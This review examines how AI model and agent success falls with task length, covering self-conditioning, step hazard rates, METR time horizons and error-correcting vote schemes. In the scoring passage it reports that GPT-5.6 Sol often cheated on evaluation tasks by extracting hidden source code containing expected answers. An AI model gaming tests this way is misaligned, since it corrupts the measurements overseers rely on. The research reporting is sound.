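Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped rapidly on larger ones, often by more than 50 percent. They call this "reasoning collapse" and define its threshold as the level of complexity at which accuracy falls fastest.

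Any declining curve has a point where it falls fastest, so finding one doesn't show that anything broke there. Utsho and colleagues also argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But when they apply the product formula to the Tower of Hanoi, it predicts a sharp drop as disks are added, even for a model that follows the algorithm and makes rare, random errors.

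Raju and Netrapalli's model has a threshold in the size of the internal error. Average accuracy still falls smoothly as tasks get longer, because problems of the same length don't all cross the threshold at once. In the example with q = 2, accuracy falls from 98 to 22 percent over a fourfold increase in length, from 50 to 200.

The same formula applies when models improve and the task stays the same. For a given q, accuracy depends only on rc², so less noise moves the whole curve toward longer tasks. On a task of length 400, cutting r to a quarter of its value three times raises accuracy from 6 percent to 22, then 63, then 98 percent. Since r is proportional to the square of σ, the size of the underlying errors, this takes only an eightfold reduction in σ. Under the product formula, the error rate per step would have to fall about 150-fold for the same gain. A plateau can therefore make progress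 between models look even more like a jump, although accuracy still changes continuously.

It also makes short tests less useful for warning of failures on longer tasks. With the table's parameters, a model fails about once in 9 million attempts at length 25, but more than a third of the time at length 100. A model that followed the matched exponential would fail 11 percent of the time at length 25, so a small test could reveal the problem.

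## Whether a step becomes harder inside a longer task

Success rates on whole tasks don't show whether the individual steps get harder. Suppose a model solves a 24-step task 80 percent of the time and a 48-step task 50 percent of the time. If its step accuracy were fixed, it would solve the longer task 64 percent of the time. The lower rate could mean that the first 24 steps go as well as before and the second half succeeds only 62.5 percent of the time. It could also mean that each half now succeeds about 71 percent of the time, in which case the longer task has made even its opening steps harder. To find out, researchers have to record where each run goes wrong, on tasks whose steps stay the same at every length.

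### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running sum and replies with the new sum. The model is given all the knowledge and planning it needs, so it only has to follow the instructions without error. In the main test, it had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

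The test ran seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the horizon-length formula, a model with 99 percent step accuracy would have a horizon of 69 turns. A horizon of 15 turns or less means an average step accuracy of about 95.5 percent at best.

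The first turn is an easy baseline, though, because the sum starts at zero and the model needs to do a lookup but no real addition. The sum's typical size then grows to about 220 after 15 turns and 570 after 100, so the model has to handle longer numbers. Some of the early fall in accuracy therefore comes from differences in the steps themselves.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running sum, their accuracy fell slowly. Accuracy was clearly worse on the full task, which combines lookup with the running sum. The difficulty seems to come from keeping track of a total while doing something else.

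### Errors in the conversation so far

Accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the conversation grew. A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. Long text may be harder to work with, or a model may do worse when the text contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

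When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even for these very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only the effect, not its mechanism.

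Self-conditioning can't explain why flawless runs are so short, because a run has no mistakes in its history until it has failed. The horizon of 15 turns must therefore come from ordinary slips, the longer text and the growing numbers. Self-conditioning matters for partial-credit measures, which also count errors after the first, and for work that the model could still repair.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much earlier errors could raise the error rate. Suppose a model's error rate is 1 percent when its history contains no errors, and rises by 0.8 percentage points for each percentage point of errors in the history. The long-run error rate f then satisfies f = 0.01 + 0.8f, which gives 5 percent. A model with a 0.5 percent error rate after an error-free history ends up at 2.5 percent. Under these assumptions, the feedback multiplies every model's error rate by five, so it lowers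 partial-credit scores but doesn't turn smooth progress into a jump.

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger of up to 400 records one at a time, which included numbering them. When Serval made one number in the model's earlier output ten too high, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 records later in all 20 runs. Every increment was right, so Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would have been perfect even though every count was wrong. When reminded of the true count before each message, the model corrected its count within two records.

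Length also affected the parts of the ledger task unevenly. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before. It never miscounted in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 percent per step, although the data can't rule out a modest rise. But the hazard rate for errors in reporting whether a code had appeared before rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

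When the earlier copy of a code was 5 or 40 records back, the model didn't miss a larger share of repeats late in the run than early on. The additional errors were missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records back, which can only recur late, and new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. Those false alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The instruction stayed the same, but the model had to compare each code with an ever longer list.

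### What thinking changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out working before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. The software also deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. The working that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

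Simpler remedies were less effective. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, because the checks were long and contained their own mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It also shortens the text, in addition to removing earlier errors from view.

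*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on thinking to overcome earlier mistakes. The researchers put a wrong solution into a conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model to solve the problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38 percent worse on math problems about shapes and 40 percent worse on coding. Gemini had up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. In smaller open models, performance fell by at least another 14 percent when the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

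In these experiments the model could copy the wrong answer, whereas each turn of the running sum needs a new answer. Thinking may stop errors from spreading to new questions without stopping a model from repeating an old answer. Training can reduce the problem. Open models trained on conversations with planted errors did 43 to 60 percent better in such conversations than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

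Thinking also let models do far more of the running sum at once. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. The table below shows the results for thinking models, all from 2025. The last column gives the constant error rate per step that would produce each result.

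| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Newer models have replaced all four. The figures were rough even at the time, because the researchers ran each test only 20 to 50 times. With 20 runs, a typical sampling error of nine percentage points corresponds to an error of about 50% in the length. The implied error rates also include any mistakes that a model caught and fixed in its working.

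### The same 24 steps at two lengths

In the running sum, a later turn differs from an earlier one in several ways. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, avoided this problem by comparing the same steps inside a short task and a long one. The model starts with a digit. At each step it multiplies the current value by a number from one list, adds a number from another, and reports the result. Raju and Netrapalli had used this kind of task, but Zhao built the problems so that each 24-step version was the first half of a 48-step version. All the values stayed between 0 and 9, so the numbers didn't grow.

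In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with thinking switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72 percent) when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The model did better with the short version on 65 problems, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. Its average error rate on these 24 steps more than doubled in the longer task, from about 0.6 to 1.4 percent per step.

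The fixed-rate calculation greatly overestimates success here. Squaring 87 percent gives a 76 percent chance of getting all 48 steps right, and differences in difficulty between problems would only raise that figure. But only 72 percent of the runs were still correct halfway through, and Zhao's results imply that at most 22 percent were correct to the end. So in this experiment, the change in step accuracy accounts for much more of the loss than a fixed error rate compounding over more steps.

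The effect held up on two new sets of 100 problems, with gaps of 9.5 to 14 points on the shared steps. Because 24 steps were too easy for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Zhao tested it on 48 and 96 steps and found a gap of 31.5 points on the first 48. The model gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 long runs, but the gap would still be at least 22.8 points if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps.

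In Qwen3-8B, most of the extra failures came late in the steps that both versions shared. With its developers' recommended settings, the gap was only 2 points after 18 steps, but the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent in the 24-step version and 13.4 percent in the 48-step version. In gpt-oss-20b, the extra failures began earlier in the shared part. Its failure rate on steps 25 to 30 was 1.6 percent in the 48-step version and 7.2 percent in the 96-step version.

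This is evidence against formulas like the one by Guo and colleagues, in which the error rate depends only on how many steps the model has already taken. Such formulas predict the same accuracy on the first 24 steps whatever comes afterward. The results fit better with Raju and Netrapalli's suggestion that irrelevant tokens disturb the model's attention, because the longer version contains 24 pairs of numbers that the early steps don't need. But that suggestion doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B did so well up to step 18.

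### Longer lists or more steps

The 48-step version has longer lists of numbers and requires more values. Zhao separated the effects of these two changes by giving the model the long lists and asking for only the first half of the values. This required an added instruction about where to stop, so Zhao also tested that instruction with short lists. The table shows how many percentage points each change lowered the score on the shared steps.

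| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More requested steps | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole loss, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. The effect of asking for more steps was too small to distinguish from zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps accounts for much of the rest. The last comparison is slightly confounded, because the version that asks for every value also leaves out the added sentence.

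It isn't clear why a slightly longer list reduces accuracy so much. The model might be reading the wrong entry, since 727 of 1,066 wrong values were what it would have got by using an entry one or two places away. But 402 of the wrong values also matched an entry five or six places away, so many of these matches must be coincidences. The model also wrote 42 percent more text with longer lists, and the extra working could have caused the errors.

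Zhao then posed steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task that started from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task, so the later steps were evidently no harder in themselves. The fresh start shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier working, and either change could have helped. In practice, this method requires someone to know the correct value at the halfway point. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes a method that needs no outside help, in which a model condenses its earlier work and learns to imitate its own behavior on short texts.

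Steps can get harder even when none depends on another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put up to 20 of them into one prompt. They graded each question on its own, so errors could not compound. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions still fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten at a time.

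Li and colleagues attribute this to models writing less working per question when a prompt contains more questions. With k questions, the working on each shrank roughly in proportion to k^(−0.54) in the median case. Each of ten questions therefore got about 29 percent of the working it would get alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that normally needed long working and hardly changed on simple factual questions. Shorter working can't be the main cause in Zhao's chains, because Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step in the longer version (195 tokens against 144). When Zhao replaced the chain with independent calculations, the text per step did shrink, from 54 tokens to 48, and accuracy on the shared steps fell by 3.6 points.

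The product formula therefore needs a step accuracy measured at the length in question, because a figure taken from short tasks will be too high. A better model can improve on long tasks both by making fewer errors on short ones and by losing less accuracy as the task grows. Sinha and colleagues found signs of the second effect. When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, even though most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

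### From drills to real work

Running sums and chains of digits are simple exercises that a few lines of code could do perfectly. Each step has one right result, and the scoring gives no credit for a later correction. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks offer many possible actions and often several good plans, and they expect that training on such exercises could change the results. Zhao's experiments cover one type of problem and two open models much smaller than the leading ones.

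Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But they based these estimates on descriptions of the failures, and an agent may repeat a useless action simply because it can't find a better one.

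Step-by-step labels don't settle whether steps become harder in longer tasks either. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. On GAIA, 62.6 percent of the steps in failed runs were wrong, compared with 12.4 percent in successful runs. Early mistakes may lead to later ones, but some of the gap comes from the labeling rule, which counts every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Harder tasks would also produce both more failures and more wrong steps.

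Tests that count completed parts of a long task suggest that the effect of length varies between agents. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), one agent completed 94 percent of its local goals on the smallest workload and 91 percent on a workload eight times as large, while its success on whole tasks fell from 67 to 3 percent. A nearly constant error rate would produce this pattern. Another agent's share of completed local goals fell from 79 to 6 percent over the same range, though a drop that steep may be partly due to the agent stopping early. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

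*ChainWorld* (2026) tested four models on chains of ordinary desktop tasks. Three of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more chains when given the tasks one at a time than when given them all at once, with the same total number of actions allowed. This agrees with the finding that a longer request makes each part harder, although the two arrangements also let the agents divide their actions differently.

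Cleaning up the history helped with the running sum, but it can make agents less accurate because their mistakes also remain outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that were filling in a grid at 319 points where it contained a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. When the researchers rewrote the record to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of the next few entries that ended up correct fell from 50 to 44 percent. When they left the mistake visible and added a note with the correct value, the share was 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note with no information. The original mistakes came from other models, so the experiment tests the effect of a misleading record, not how a model reacts to its own errors.

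## Success rates of AI agents on tasks of different lengths

A program can count the steps in running sums and disk puzzles, but not in most of the work that people want from AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its data cover tasks from one second to more than 20 hours. Analysts have interpreted these data in three ways: an agent's hazard rate stays constant during a task, it falls, or it may well rise.

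### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. An agent then attempts every task several times.

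For each agent, METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β = 1.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

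### Horizons in 2026

METR began with 170 tasks and expanded the set in its January 2026 update to 228, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. The table gives horizons on the larger set. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's June 2026 evaluation.

| Model | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval |
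|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 5–40 |

In January, METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's figures of about one human working week for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and roughly 3.6 months for the doubling time.

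The longest horizons are the least certain. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours on its 228-task suite unreliable. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The other times are estimates, and METR calculated in a March 2026 note that one in five estimates is off by more than a factor of four. A handful of tasks can also change a horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7.

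Scoring can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Leaving out those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same.

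### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the fall in success with length. An agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human time, so its success rate on a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its 50% horizon. This is the product formula with minutes in place of tokens, so doubling the task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. T is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. However far the agent has already got without failing, it has an even chance of getting through another stretch of length T.

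With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord judged this close enough, given the noise. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not compare them with a formal test.

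Ord's model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Halving the hazard rate doubles both horizons. But this is weak evidence for the model, because any curve that kept its shape as AI agents improved would also make the two horizons grow at the same rate.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. It was about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give 6 percent at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures.

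A constant failure rate also fits later agents less well. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Ord's formula would give nearly 4 hours.

### A falling chance of failure

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale, and the shape parameter k sets how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k = 1, as in Ord's model, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40 percent of what it was after one hour.

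Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Newer models had a longer timescale, but their k had hardly changed.

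The value of k matters most when the required success rate is very high. The next table applies the Weibull formula to agents that all have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Shape k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| 0.9 | 34 minutes | 65 seconds | 9% |
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 | 6 minutes | 0.08 seconds | 31% |

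With a lower k, an agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and fails more often on shorter ones. Nobody does any task in 0.08 seconds, so the formula must break down at some task length above that.

The data don't determine the 99% horizon. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is twenty times longer under METR's curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

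Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and this also affects the estimate of k. If an agent fails one task in 200 for a reason unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, a Weibull fit can only treat this as a high hazard rate in the first seconds, which pushes k down. Failures on easy tasks also make METR's own curve shallower. When METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and then refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, because the new curve could be steeper.

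### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A more basic objection, which Ord had raised himself in a 2025 footnote, is that METR's curves average over different tasks. If agents are more likely to fail per minute on some tasks than on others, the hazard rate can appear to fall over time even if it is constant within every task. Similarly, a mix of easy and hard problems can make a model seem to improve during an answer.

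Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for a given agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours. The last column shows the hazard rate that someone would calculate if they saw only the average success rate at each length.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
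| 30 minutes | 50% | 92% | 71% | 1.0% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 0.75% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 0.45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.30% |
| 8 hours | 0.002% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.29% |

The true failure rates are constant, at 2.3 percent per minute on hard tasks and 0.29 percent on easy ones. The apparent failure rate falls because nearly all the remaining successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the average success rates at 30 minutes and 4 hours has k = 0.67, well within the range that Hamilton found.

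The low k for people may have a similar cause. METR's human results combine people of different ability, so the group's hazard rate could fall even if each person's rate were constant.

METR's tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models. According to Zhao, it found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent predicted if attempts were independent.

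Zhao proves that the horizon curve alone cannot show whether the hazard rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises. He assumes that each task's hazard rate is a common rate multiplied by the task's own difficulty factor, and that difficulty has the same distribution at every length. If METR's curve fits with slope β, any k of at least β can produce exactly that curve, given a suitable mix of difficulties. With β = 0.8, the hazard rate within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). Testing more tasks would not distinguish these cases, because all three give the same success rate at every length.

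The same limit applies to Weibull fits. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates (k = 1) and widely varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with Ord's original model and don't imply his revision. The curve shows whether the hazard rate rises or falls only when β is above 1. Under Zhao's assumptions, the hazard rate then rises, at least at first.

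### What repeated attempts add

Repeated attempts at the same task carry more information because they share its difficulty. If a task has length t and difficulty factor Z, one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a constant. Two independent attempts both succeed with the square of this probability. Squaring doubles the exponent, so two successes are as likely as one success on equally difficult tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. Zhao estimates k by plotting both success rates against task length and measuring the shift between the curves.

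The table applies the method at the 50% horizon for a curve with β = 0.8.

| Hazard rate within a task | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

More agreement between attempts means that tasks of the same length differ more in difficulty. These differences flatten the average curve, so the curve for any single task must be steeper than the average.

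METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough comparison. If the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on each of the rest, two attempts at the same task both succeed 42 percent of the time. This is close to the value in the last row, and GPT-5's curve has a slope of about 0.8.

Zhao applied the method to METR's published results for individual runs. No model's 95% interval implied a falling hazard rate in any of his main analyses. For leading models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates mostly implied a rising rate. This held for all five leading models in the data from the 170-task suite and for nine of ten in the data from the larger suite. For Opus 4.6, the horizon curve has β = 0.6, which allows any k of at least 0.6, while repeated attempts give a k of about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4.

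These estimates could be too high if attempts have the same outcome for reasons other than difficulty. For example, a server problem might make every attempt in a batch fail. Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of attempts from different batches. The rate still rose for all five leading models in the older data, but for only three of the five models in the newer data that had enough such pairs. The interval for Opus 4.6 now just included a constant rate.

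The results also depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people, the intervals for all ten leading models in the newer data included a constant hazard rate. In the older data, three of five models still showed a rising rate. The evidence against a falling hazard rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rising one.

As with chains of steps, success on longer tasks could be lower because those tasks are harder from the start. Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 would therefore not show that agents become more likely to fail as they work.

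METR runs each task at one length and records only the final result, so its data usually can't distinguish these two explanations, whatever the statistical method. Zhao tested the same steps at two task lengths and found that steps did get harder inside a longer task. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the beginning, the estimate of k will be higher than its true value within tasks. Building tasks with matching beginnings and recording whether the agent is still on track at fixed checkpoints would help separate the two explanations.

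### Human time, tokens and difficulty

METR's curves are limited evidence about long outputs because they measure task length in human time, not in tokens. A programmer may spend an hour looking up how a library works and then write ten lines of code, while a model that already knows the library writes them at once. METR also deliberately leaves out some of the longest outputs. It counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A test that required all 1,000 answers to be right would be an ideal long task for the product formula.

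Measuring task length by human time doesn't hold difficulty fixed either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI models varies with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Success rates therefore fall much less between 2 and 30 minutes than they would with a constant hazard rate, under which a model that succeeds on 90 percent of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21 percent of 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 also takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

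METR scores only the finished work, so the hazard rate in these analyses reflects only errors that the agent never fixes. It can't be converted into a per-token accuracy, and METR's data don't show whether small errors on individual tokens add up.

They do bear on how suddenly an agent might become able to do a particular long task. The table assumes that a better model affects success the same way a shorter task would, so that doubling the horizon has the same effect as halving the task. It shows two doublings, from a horizon half as long as the task to one twice as long, using the estimates for Opus 4.6 in the first and last rows. In each case, the success rate is 50 percent when the horizon equals the task's length.

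| What the tester measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many tasks of one length (β = 0.6) | 40% | 60% |
| One task, constant hazard rate (k = 1) | 25% | 71% |
| One task, k = 1.9 | 8% | 83% |

At the pace METR measured for the period since 2024, two doublings take about six months. If Zhao's estimate for Opus 4.6 is roughly right, in that time an agent could go from nearly always failing a given task to usually completing it, while its average success rate over a varied set of equally long tasks rose by only 20 points. This would be true whether the task is hard because it has many steps or because it needs one difficult idea.

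## Systems that check and correct each step

The product formula gives the chance that a model never makes a mistake. Long tasks are much easier if each mistake is caught before the next step builds on it. A system can do this by having the model generate each step several times and taking a vote, or by checking each step with a program that rejects invalid ones.

### A million moves without an error

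Reasoning models that wrote out whole solutions to the Tower of Hanoi began to fail at seven or eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before replying.

Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt.

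The system repeatedly samples replies for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.

Before the vote, MAKER also discards replies as suspect if they run past 750 tokens or break the required format. Roughly 10 percent of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. In one very long reply, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where there should have been only one, and reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens.

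The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, but in the experiments with running sums and digit chains, steps got harder when they were part of a longer task. MAKER avoids most of this added difficulty because the prompt for the millionth move is no longer than the prompt for the first.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. This is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the probability of the original sequence, whatever w is. Every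 winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of a wrong and a right decision. Therefore

P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With k = 1, the first vote decides, so the formula gives p. At p = 0.99, raising the required lead k by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions | Success over a million steps | Success over a billion steps |
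|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | practically zero |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 90% |

Over s steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is about s × ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep this number at some small value δ, the system needs

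k ≈ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At p = 0.99, raising k by one allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The price is also modest. A decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, which is 4.1 for k = 4, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s.

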